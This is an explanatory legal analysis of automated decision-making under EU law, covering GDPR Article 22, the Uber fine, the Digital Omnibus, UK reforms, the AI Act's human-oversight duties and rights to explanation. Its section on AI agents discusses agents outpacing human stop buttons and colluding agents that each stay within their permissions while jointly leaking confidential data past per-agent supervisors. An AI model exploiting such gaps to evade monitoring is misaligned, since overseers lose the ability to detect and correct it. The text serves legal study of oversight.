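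Once scoring counts as a decision, the agency needs an exception. Marta has no contract with the agency, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller, so the agency can argue that her loan contract with the bank is enough. It would still have to show that scoring is necessary for that contract. Alternatively, the agency could rely on national legislation. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision on credit scores, because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. A German government bill of 2024 would have added a provision on calculating scores, but the parliamentary term ended before it passed.

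OQ's lender had, at least formally, made its own decision, but the Court asked how strongly it relied on the credit score, not whether a bank employee had looked at her file. If a company adds a human reviewer who almost always follows the result of an earlier automated step, that step may therefore still count as a solely automated decision.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the ride-hailing company, for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the French data protection authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took the lead under the GDPR's system for cross-border cases.

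The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition by making these decisions fully automatically, and that it had not told drivers enough about them.

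The permanent deactivations satisfy the three conditions fairly easily, assuming nobody reviewed them. The temporary ones are more debatable. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that a short automatic block after a fraud signal didn't affect drivers significantly, because it had no lasting effect. But a driver who leases a car for €250 a week and loses access to the app for ten days still owes the lease payments. The Dutch authority's view, which ties the harm to the income lost during deactivation, fits the wording of Article 22 better than a test based on duration alone.

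Uber has ended the violations, according to the EDPB, but has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal could depend on evidence about who looked at what between 2018 and 2022, as the case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did. The drivers receive none of the fine, so those who lost income would have to claim compensation separately, under the GDPR or their contracts.

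Earlier complaints about automated decisions mostly produced orders to disclose information. A fine this large makes paying people to review deactivations properly look cheap to other platforms.

### How a public authority can use the rule

A benefits office rarely has a contract with claimants and can't rely on their consent, so it needs a law that authorises the automated decision. Many of the national provisions in the previous section exist for this reason. Article 22 also partly settles the Italian dispute about second-degree legality. Even if a program is only a tool, an office that lets it decide personal claims without a person assessing the outcome needs legal authority to do so, separate from its power to pay rent support.

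However, the law doesn't have to be specific to a single program or benefit. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as areas where states might authorise automation, and the article refers only to a law that applies to the controller and contains "suitable measures" to protect the person. A general procedure act might be enough, though Civitarese Matteucci would want more than that.

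The wording of the article's list of minimum safeguards, which begins with human intervention, covers only decisions based on a contract or consent, so a government could have concluded that its own laws may omit human intervention. In *SCHUFA* the CJEU relied on recital 71 to hold that a national law authorising automated decisions must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision, as well as duties to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The rest of the GDPR also applies, so a state can't authorise profiling that breaks the general rules on accuracy or on using no more data than necessary.

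Sweden's provision allowing decisions "automatically" seems weak by this standard. The Swedish government can reply that the same act also gives people rights to a hearing, reasons and appeal. Those rights help Ana put her case, but they barely cover statistical methods, so this defence is easier to make for the income test than for a learned model.

Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 applies nearly the same rule to the EU's own institutions. It has the same three exceptions, but the one for decisions authorised by law covers only authorisation by EU law. If the Commission used software alone to reject a job applicant, she would rely on Article 24.

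Police forces and prosecutors come under Directive 2016/680. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. There is no exception for contracts or consent, which is sensible because a suspect's consent would mean little. The word "adverse" makes the rule narrower than Article 22 in one respect, because a decision with purely favourable legal effects is less likely to fall within it. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, and no national law can lift that ban.

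### The Digital Omnibus proposal

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data, privacy and cybersecurity law. It would reword Article 22 so that a significant decision may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if the controller could have made the decision another way.

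European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects to both changes. It describes the first as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions, and says this would weaken the article as a structural safeguard (EDRi, 2026). That seems overstated, because "only where" would still make every other significant automated decision unlawful, and nobody would have to invoke a right first. The new wording would also remove the word on which Tosoni based his argument. However, courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a controller's lawyers would certainly argue that conditions for a permission should be read more generously.

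The second change would matter more. At present an employer with 300 applications has trouble showing that it needs software to reject people, because a member of staff could read the applications in a few days. Under the proposal that would no longer count against the employer, which would only have to show that it needs to choose among applicants before hiring one. Every employer needs to do this, and much the same is true of lenders, insurers and letting agents. Rejected applicants could still ask for human intervention, so in most private-sector cases the proposal would move human judgement from before the decision to after it.

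The change would make little difference to public authorities such as Ana's office, because they would still need a law.

The proposal conflicts with the data protection authorities' guidelines, which the EDPB endorsed in 2018 and which make the availability of a less intrusive method decisive. The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the whole package on 11 February 2026. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that the presidency, the government chairing the Council's meetings, took the opinion into account in its April draft. The presidency postponed the matching changes to the regulation for EU institutions.

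Many national governments were sceptical of the package for another reason. According to a Council of the EU note to ambassadors dated 1 June 2026, they complained repeatedly that the Commission had published no impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. By then they had seen a first compromise text, dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that text because it appeared to remove both the change to the structure of Article 22 and a new definition of personal data.

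The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST-14756-2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Public debate has mostly concerned other parts of the 179-page document. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, concentrates on cookies and pseudonymised data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) concentrates on those subjects and security incident reporting. If the October position follows the February draft on Article 22, the Council will enter the talks defending the article's present text, and the Commission's version will need support in Parliament to be adopted.

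Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament has no position yet, but Rudl expects it to adopt one in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does. In March, the heads of government asked for agreement on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026, so this one will be late. Trade unions are likely to press for the current wording. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a study from the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded in November that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law takes effect.

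### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A controller may now make most kinds of significant decision solely by automated means, even if none of the three exceptions applies. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest, but it cannot rely on the new basis the act created for purposes like crime prevention.

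Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This puts the Working Party's idea into legislation and suggests that a reviewer's involvement is less likely to count as meaningful if they rely heavily on a score. But the government can issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement are meaningful and which effects are significant, so the test may change without a new act.

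Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For sensitive data, Article 22B keeps something close to the EU rule. The controller needs either explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

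If an employer's software rejected 280 of 300 job applications and nobody read them, the employer would probably be breaking the law in the EU today. In the UK, it may do this if the software uses no sensitive data and rejected applicants can get a person to look again. To get that review, an applicant would have to read the rejection, understand that a program wrote it, and believe that asking was worth the trouble. If 10 of the 280 ask, the employer saves work by reading 10 applications instead of 280, while the other 270 applicants depend entirely on the software being right.

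Defenders of the British approach can fairly reply that the EU rule doesn't ensure that anyone reads the 280 applications properly either, since the employer can assign someone to skim them. Tom may be better off with an openly automated decision and a good route to a human than with a nominal review that he can't challenge under Article 22 because a person appears to be involved. The Commission seems to have found the British rules tolerable. In December 2025 it renewed its finding that the UK protects personal data adequately, which lets data flow freely from the EU to the UK.

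The change is smaller for British public bodies than for companies, because data protection law was never their only constraint. A benefits office no longer needs an exception under Article 22, but it still needs the legal power to let a computer decide, which section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 grants.

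## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Data protection law regulates individual decisions according to whether a person weighed them. The AI Act regulates the systems behind decisions and classifies them by use. Almost no rules apply to a program that measures how similar two texts are when a bookshop uses it to recommend novels, but the same program is a high-risk AI system when an employer uses it to match CVs to a job description. The provider that sells it and the employer that deploys it then both have duties. Most of these duties don't apply until December 2027, because the EU postponed them in the summer of 2026.

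Some automated decisions fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* advises checking first whether a system is AI. Ana's income test almost certainly isn't AI, but her error score of 0.74 comes from a learned model, so the Act can apply to it.

### Uses the Act forbids

Article 5 has banned a handful of AI uses since February 2025, including estimating the risk that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police can't use a model to flag a 19-year-old as a likely burglar from his age, address and debts alone. If a fingerprint already links him to a break-in, detectives may use AI to help assess his part in it, because their suspicion started from a fact about the crime.

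The word "solely" weakens this ban much as it weakens Article 22 of the GDPR. A model that also uses verifiable facts, such as past convictions, would arguably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

Benefit fraud is a crime in most countries, so a score that predicted fraud from claimants' profiles alone might be illegal too. Ana's score is less likely to be illegal because it estimates whether her claim contains an error, which may be an honest one, provided the office doesn't start treating it as a fraud prediction.

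Article 5 also forbids some kinds of social scoring, such as cutting a tenant's rent support because she returned library books late. Employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child.

### The high-risk list and its exemption

The high-risk list in Annex III covers most fields in which authorities decide about individuals. It includes AI that authorities use to judge eligibility for essential support, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. In migration, it includes AI that assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps officials examine asylum and visa applications. In policing, it includes tools for judging the reliability of evidence and the risk of reoffending. In employment, it covers AI used to filter applications, monitor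 staff, or make decisions on promotion or dismissal.

A system in one of these fields can still escape the high-risk rules. Under *Article 6*, a provider can claim an exemption if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying the figures from Ana's payslips into a table.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as an officer's letter that needs plainer wording.
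- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. It might show that one officer refuses hardship payments twice as often as she used to.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a lease.

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't exempt a system that profiles people. Ana's score is profiling because it evaluates her from data about her pay. The exemption is therefore unavailable, even if the supplier argues that the score is preparatory because it only selects files for an inspector.

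The supplier could argue instead that choosing files for inspection isn't the same as judging eligibility, so the score was never covered by Annex III. The argument has some support, because Annex III doesn't mention selection for inspection. However, an inspection can lead the office to reduce or reclaim a benefit. The drafters also expressly excluded fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring but not from the one on benefits, which suggests that they meant the benefits entry to cover it.

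The provider makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and must register the system, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft exempts a component only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting one scoring system into several small programs.

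*Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) points out that a harmless system can leave the high-risk category, but a system outside the category does not enter it just because its effects turn out to be severe. For example, software that decides which claims officers open first may well not be on the high-risk list, even though it could leave a tenant without rent money for months. The paper suggests that courts and authorities fill this gap by applying the principle of proportionality, which requires official measures to be no more burdensome than necessary.

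### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that holds back doubtful cases, or specify steps for the deployer, such as a weekly check of a sample. Both kinds of safeguard must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

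Human overseers must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Ana's officer would need to know that inspectors chose the files used to train the model, and that it may overstate the risk for people with irregular pay. The officer should also be able to see if the share of claims scoring above 0.70 rose from 8% to 13% in a week.

They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite good reason to doubt it. Awareness may not be enough, since experiments on reviewers suggest that people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice.

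They must interpret the output correctly. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.74 means that about 74 in 100 claims like Ana's contain an error. It doesn't mean that Ana is probably cheating, because many of those errors will be honest mistakes.

The people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer who needs her manager's signature to depart from the system's score, but not to follow it, does not have this power in practice.

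Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. A safe state is easy to picture for a factory robot, which stops moving. But if Ana's office pays nobody until the score arrives, stopping the software leaves every new claimant without money. The designers would have to ensure that pressing the button sends claims to officers or lets payments continue.

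Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them accepts one false match in ten, and they judge independently, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If the second checker can see the first one's answer, much of that benefit disappears.

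EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for the police and for migration, border control and asylum authorities. These authorities are the most likely users, so the exception could cover many of the cases the rule was meant for. Under Article 26, police still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

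### One benefits office and its risk score

Suppose Ana's office buys its score from a software company after the duties take effect. The company is the provider, so it must manage the system's risks, check the training data, build in automatic logging and write instructions that explain the score's limits. For a benefits system, the company assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the design. If the office had built the model itself, it would have these duties as well.

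Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score applicants. They found that the provider of such a system may lack the technical details to show that the system complies with the Act, and that the employer then has trouble overseeing it. A benefits office would face the same problem if its supplier had built its scoring system on another company's model.

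Before using the system, the office must assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. The office must describe how it will use the score, how often and for how long, whom this will affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. For example, it would have to record that inspectors may question tenants with irregular pay more often than others, and what it plans to do about this.

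*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a member state may require a more rigorous assessment from its own authorities. Providers' duties, however, are fully harmonised so that AI products can circulate freely within the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the office's daily duties. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it gives three inspectors 9,000 flagged files a month, each has about three minutes per file, which is hardly enough time to count as support. The office must also ensure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The register records pay by the date employers paid it, so a tenant who receives back pay looks richer than she is. The office should therefore find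 out how much the score depends on recorded pay.

A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. It must tell Ana that she is subject to the system, and Article 86 gives her a separate right to an explanation of some decisions. It must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Since a court might hear Ana's appeal a year after the refusal, the office would be wise to keep them longer.

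In June, the company sends out an update that gives irregular pay more weight. Inspectors find that most of the newly flagged claims are correct. If the office has reason to think that the system may endanger people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use of the system and inform both the company and the authority that enforces the Act. The office can't keep using the score while it waits for a corrected version.

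In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, risk-scoring algorithms wrongly labelled thousands of families as fraudsters, a kind of failure that officials carrying out these duties should catch early. Kastanas and Pavlidis describe how minor discrepancies led to severe sanctions, including the withdrawal of benefits, without adequate examination of the individual case. Officials with the power to suspend the scoring could have limited the algorithms' damage, but the AI Act wouldn't have made the sanctions themselves less severe.

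The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by an association of privacy professionals, describes the belief that oversight is "the vendor's job" as a common misconception among deployers. Each member state decides how far a public body that makes this mistake can be fined.

### The power to intervene and the duty to decide

The office could fulfil all these duties while nobody reads Ana's file. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to step in, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR asks whether the decision was solely automated. The two rules apply side by side, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from a few special provisions. They cover different parts of the office's software:

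| Software in Ana's office | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Income test that refuses claims by itself | Doesn't apply, because the test isn't AI | Applies |
| Error score that an inspector weighs with other evidence | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| Learned model that refuses claims by itself | Applies | Applies |
| AI tool that translates leases | Doesn't apply, because of the exemption | Doesn't apply |

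Baum and Laux suggest that a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, because a person's position in a process is weak evidence of how good their judgement is. A gate guarantees only that someone signs off before the decision takes effect. Human oversight, as they define it, also requires the overseer to be prepared and able to intervene effectively. An overseer who watches and rightly does nothing still protects people, because she would have stopped a bad decision.

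Suppose the program prepares 300 refusals a day, of which 15 are wrong. An officer who must sign all of them has 96 seconds for each and will probably miss most of the mistakes. If she has to look only at the 20 cases where the form and the register disagree, she has 24 minutes for each, enough to ring Ana and ask about the €300. If 12 of the 15 mistakes are among those 20, she could correct most of them, but the other three tenants would still receive wrongful refusals that nobody had read.

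The cases of those three tenants show the weakness of relying on supervision. Except in a recital about judges, the AI Act doesn't require a person to make the final decision in each case. If a statute satisfied Article 22 by authorising automatic refusals with suitable safeguards, the office could supervise its model well and still refuse 280 people a day without anyone reading their cases. The tenants could ask for human intervention afterwards, but that right comes from data protection law, not the AI Act. Italy's Law 132 goes further for AI systems by leaving the decision to a person.

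Compulsory sign-off might not save the three tenants either, because the officer would be rushing through their files too. The choice between compulsory sign-off and a power to intervene therefore depends heavily on how well the office can predict which files need attention. If the mistakes occur at random, an officer who checks 20 selected files will miss nearly all of them.

### When the duties begin

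The duties on Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted its position on a delay on 16 June 2026, and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It is also known as a Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

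The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits, policing, migration and employment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The regulation did not change Articles 14 and 26. It lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the Article 27 assessment, and requires the Commission's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire for them. It also relaxed a general duty to train staff, so organisations must take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. Article 26 will still require proper training for the people who oversee high-risk systems. From 2 December 2026, the regulation also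 bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent.

If a provider puts a recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If Ana's office bought its score in 2026 and the design hasn't changed, she may have to wait until then for the protection of Articles 14 and 26, though the GDPR applies throughout.

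### Records that could prove oversight

Once the duties apply, an office will have to show that its oversight was effective. A signature on file doesn't show what the person who approved the result saw. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) warns that it is hard to say when a person understands a system well enough or has recognised automation bias, and harder still to design a test for it.

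*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, illustrates this with a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may need to show what information she had, which model version she used and what confidence level the recommendation had.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) offers a more precise test of whether a record can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a human could have intervened. The record must place events in the relevant legal categories and contain the relationship between them on which the answer depends. Whether someone could have intervened depends on who had the authority to do so at that moment and whether there was time to use it.

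Suppose the log for Ana's claim shows that the program prepared the refusal at 16:02 and sent it at midnight. If the only officer with permission to cancel refusals went home at 16:30, she had 28 minutes to cancel it, rather than almost eight hours. If she was on holiday, she had no time at all. An adequate record would include her name, evidence that she had the authority that afternoon, and the time the refusal reached her screen. Making the original log impossible to alter wouldn't add any of this information.

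Janssen presents the test as a minimum, because someone can falsify a detailed record, and an accurate one can document incompetent oversight. He plans to give the same cases to three groups of experts. One group will see a plain action log, another a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a full record with legal categories. If the experts with plain logs do as well as those with full records, his test is wrong or trivial. He had no results when he published the plan in July 2026. The point about authority and time is convincing without an experiment, but it is less clear how many organisations already record both.

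### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents, which choose their own sequence of steps and use other software to carry them out. Suppose an agent in Ana's office can read the register, suspend a payment and write the letter in 40 seconds. If it works on 100 claims at once, it processes 9,000 an hour. If an officer spots a mistake and presses the stop button after ten minutes, the agent will already have processed 1,500 tenants' claims.

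Baum and Laux suggest that agents may be too fast, opaque and numerous for people to correct while the agents are acting. They compare controlling agents in advance to setting a car's emergency brake, which acts before the driver can intervene but whose sensitivity people can adjust beforehand and revise later. The office could likewise limit the agent to 20 suspensions an hour until an officer has reviewed them. Baum and Laux are still working out how this anticipatory control would operate for agents.

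Rules set in advance probably don't satisfy Article 14 by themselves. The article requires that people be able to override or reverse the system's output in a particular situation, and a rule that an officer set in March doesn't let her reverse the suspension of a particular claim in April. An office that uses an AI agent to suspend claims could delay each suspension by 48 hours. The agent would still work quickly, but an officer would have time to cancel its mistakes, provided the office had enough staff to review the suspensions.

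The 2026 amendment adds no oversight rule for agents, though it mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies a certification body is qualified to assess.

Oversight is also harder when several agents work together, because each can stay within its permissions while their combined actions break a rule. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A supervisor who checks each agent's actions separately finds nothing wrong, even if a message contains information from the documents. To detect the breach, the organisation needs a record of where the information in each message came from. Even that record can fail if an agent summarises the documents without keeping the link to the source.

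## Reasons, explanations and the right to contest

Human oversight can stop a mistake while the system is running. Once a refusal has gone out, the claimant has to find the mistake herself, but Ana's notice contains only the words "income above limit". She can't object to the office counting her back pay until she knows that it did. A court can't help her much either if the office can't give a reason for the refusal, because the court then has nothing to compare with the statute. The duty to give reasons therefore limits automation even where no law mentions computers.

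### Reasons that a court can check

Article 41 of the EU Charter, on good administration, requires the EU's institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Article 47 entitles anyone whose rights under EU law are violated to an effective remedy before a court.

The CJEU linked the duty to give reasons with the right to a remedy long before the Charter existed. Georges Heylens, a Belgian who trained the Lille football team, asked France to recognise his Belgian diploma. The ministry refused, citing the opinion of a committee that had given no reasons. In 1987 the Court held that Heylens must be able to find out the reasons, so that he could decide with full knowledge of the facts whether to go to court. An office that replaced the committee with a machine-learning model and wrote "the system rated your claim as high risk" would also be citing a conclusion without the reasons for it.

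Standard forms can cause the same problem. In 2020 the Court considered two visa refusals in which the Dutch authorities had ticked a box indicating that a member state saw the applicant as a threat. The Court required them to name the objecting state and the specific ground. An authority that relies on someone else's conclusion must also obtain the reasons for it, which is hard when the conclusion is a number.

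Article 41 binds only EU bodies, so Ana can't use it against her own country's benefits office. But the CJEU treats the duty to give reasons as a general principle that national authorities must follow when they apply EU law. For a purely national benefit, she would rely on her country's procedure act, which usually contains a similar duty.

The reasons needn't be long. "The register shows €1,450 for March, and the limit is €1,400" would be enough, and a program can print it. The duty to give reasons therefore does little to hinder automating the income test, but a refusal based on a score of 0.74 would be much harder to defend.

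### Source code, general logic and one person's result

Transparency can mean publishing a program's source code, describing its general logic or explaining one person's result. For the income test, the code includes the line that compares two numbers. The general logic is that the program takes last month's pay from the register and refuses anyone above €1,400. Only an explanation of Ana's result would tell her what to write in her appeal, which is that her March figure includes €300 in arrears and she would have qualified without them.

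Source code is more useful to people who look for mistakes on the public's behalf. Electricity suppliers in Spain use a government program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting some eligible people, including some widows on pensions. Civio asked for the source code in 2018, but the authorities withheld it, and two courts upheld the refusal.

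On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court recognised Civio's right to the code. The government had cited copyright and security in refusing access. The Court thought neither justified a complete refusal, and that letting outsiders examine a program can help expose its weaknesses. The copyright argument was never strong, since a program that exists to allocate a public discount has no market that disclosure could harm.

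A widow who received the code would probably learn nothing from it, but a programmer at Civio might find the faulty condition in an afternoon. Correcting it would help every widow the program had wrongly refused. The Italian Council of State's principle of knowability is concerned with people in the widow's position, so it requires information that they can understand.

BOSCO applies written rules, so its code contains the criteria. For a learned model such as Ana's error score, the code mostly shows how the developers trained it, and an expert would also need the weights and probably the training data to assess it. Publishing a learned model is also riskier, because a fraudster who knew which features raised an error score could avoid them. Publishing the conditions for an electricity discount does not create this risk, because any household that meets them is entitled to the discount.

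### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on explaining an automated decision to the person it affects. A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency sent CK a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

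In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought that to check the result she needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

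In February 2025, by contrast, the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. A complex formula or an account of every step in the calculation doesn't satisfy that right, since neither is concise and intelligible. However complicated the system is, the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

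The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Marta, the loan applicant who scored 87 after moving house, would learn that she would have scored 92 without the move. In April 2025 a German regional court ordered something similar, requiring the agency to state what the score would have been without each item of data (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

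This method shows a person where to look, but changing one item at a time can mislead. Suppose Marta had also taken out a second credit card and scored 84, when the bank required 90. Without the move she would have scored 86, and without the card 87, so neither would seem to be the reason the bank refused her the loan. Without both, she might have scored 92. A good explanation would have to include the combination, which only the agency can find.

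Agencies usually object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, an agency that makes this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data. An Austrian rule generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a state can't decide the outcome of that balancing in advance.

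The person must still trust someone else to check the secret part, but an agency can no longer decide alone what to keep secret. The procedure is slow, though. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still settling what it required.

### Four claims against SCHUFA

German courts then had to apply this to SCHUFA, the credit agency whose scores the CJEU had classed as decisions when lenders rely on them heavily. Before the main ruling, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts had mostly kept their old positions and found new arguments for them.

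In October 2023, SCHUFA had sent one of the four claimants a letter with a table of his scores. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in SCHUFA's answers to the same bank. In the letter, SCHUFA didn't explain the difference, but rated types of data, such as the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it had weighted the most influential criteria.

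On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the rulings against SCHUFA in all four cases and sent the cases back to the Dresden court. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court held that a right to an explanation exists only if another company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculates one of the figures, the "base score", only for the person's own information. If that is true, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain that figure.

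The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, but he can't see how the bank decided, so the Federal Court made this much easier to prove. If he shows that SCHUFA sent a company his score and that an unfavourable contract decision followed at about the same time, the courts will presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA must then cast doubt on the presumption. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. If an agency sent Marta's score on Monday and the bank refused her on Wednesday, the agency would need evidence of another cause, such as a recent job loss. The agency is better placed than Marta to get that evidence because it has a contract with the bank.

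Pfitzer notes that the Federal Court expressly departed from the stricter standards of several higher regional courts, and this departure answers part of Janal's complaint. The court also rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

Where the right exists, the 2023 letters were inadequate. SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at its ratings, how it weights the types of data, and what causes obvious oddities such as widely different scores. It can't refuse by appealing generally to trade secrets. But the Federal Court found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is. The Dresden court must now decide how much detail SCHUFA owes, and the claimants may reword their requests, parts of which were too vague. Nicolas (2026) adds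 in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the claimants' legal costs are also unresolved.

Hubrig objects that people can find out how the scoring system works only after it has harmed them. Under this ruling, Marta can't demand an explanation of her score of 87 before she applies for a loan, when it would be most useful. The text of Article 15 gives the Federal Court some support, because it requires the explanation "at least" for automated decisions in the sense of Article 22, and a score that nobody has used doesn't significantly affect anyone. Hubrig's argument is stronger as policy, because a person who finds a mistake only after applying may have lost the flat before it can be corrected.

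SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve stated criteria in 2026, and a new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November. The four cases are about letters from an older system, but the Federal Court was interpreting the GDPR, so its reading will affect other scoring companies.

### Why airline passengers need a person to check

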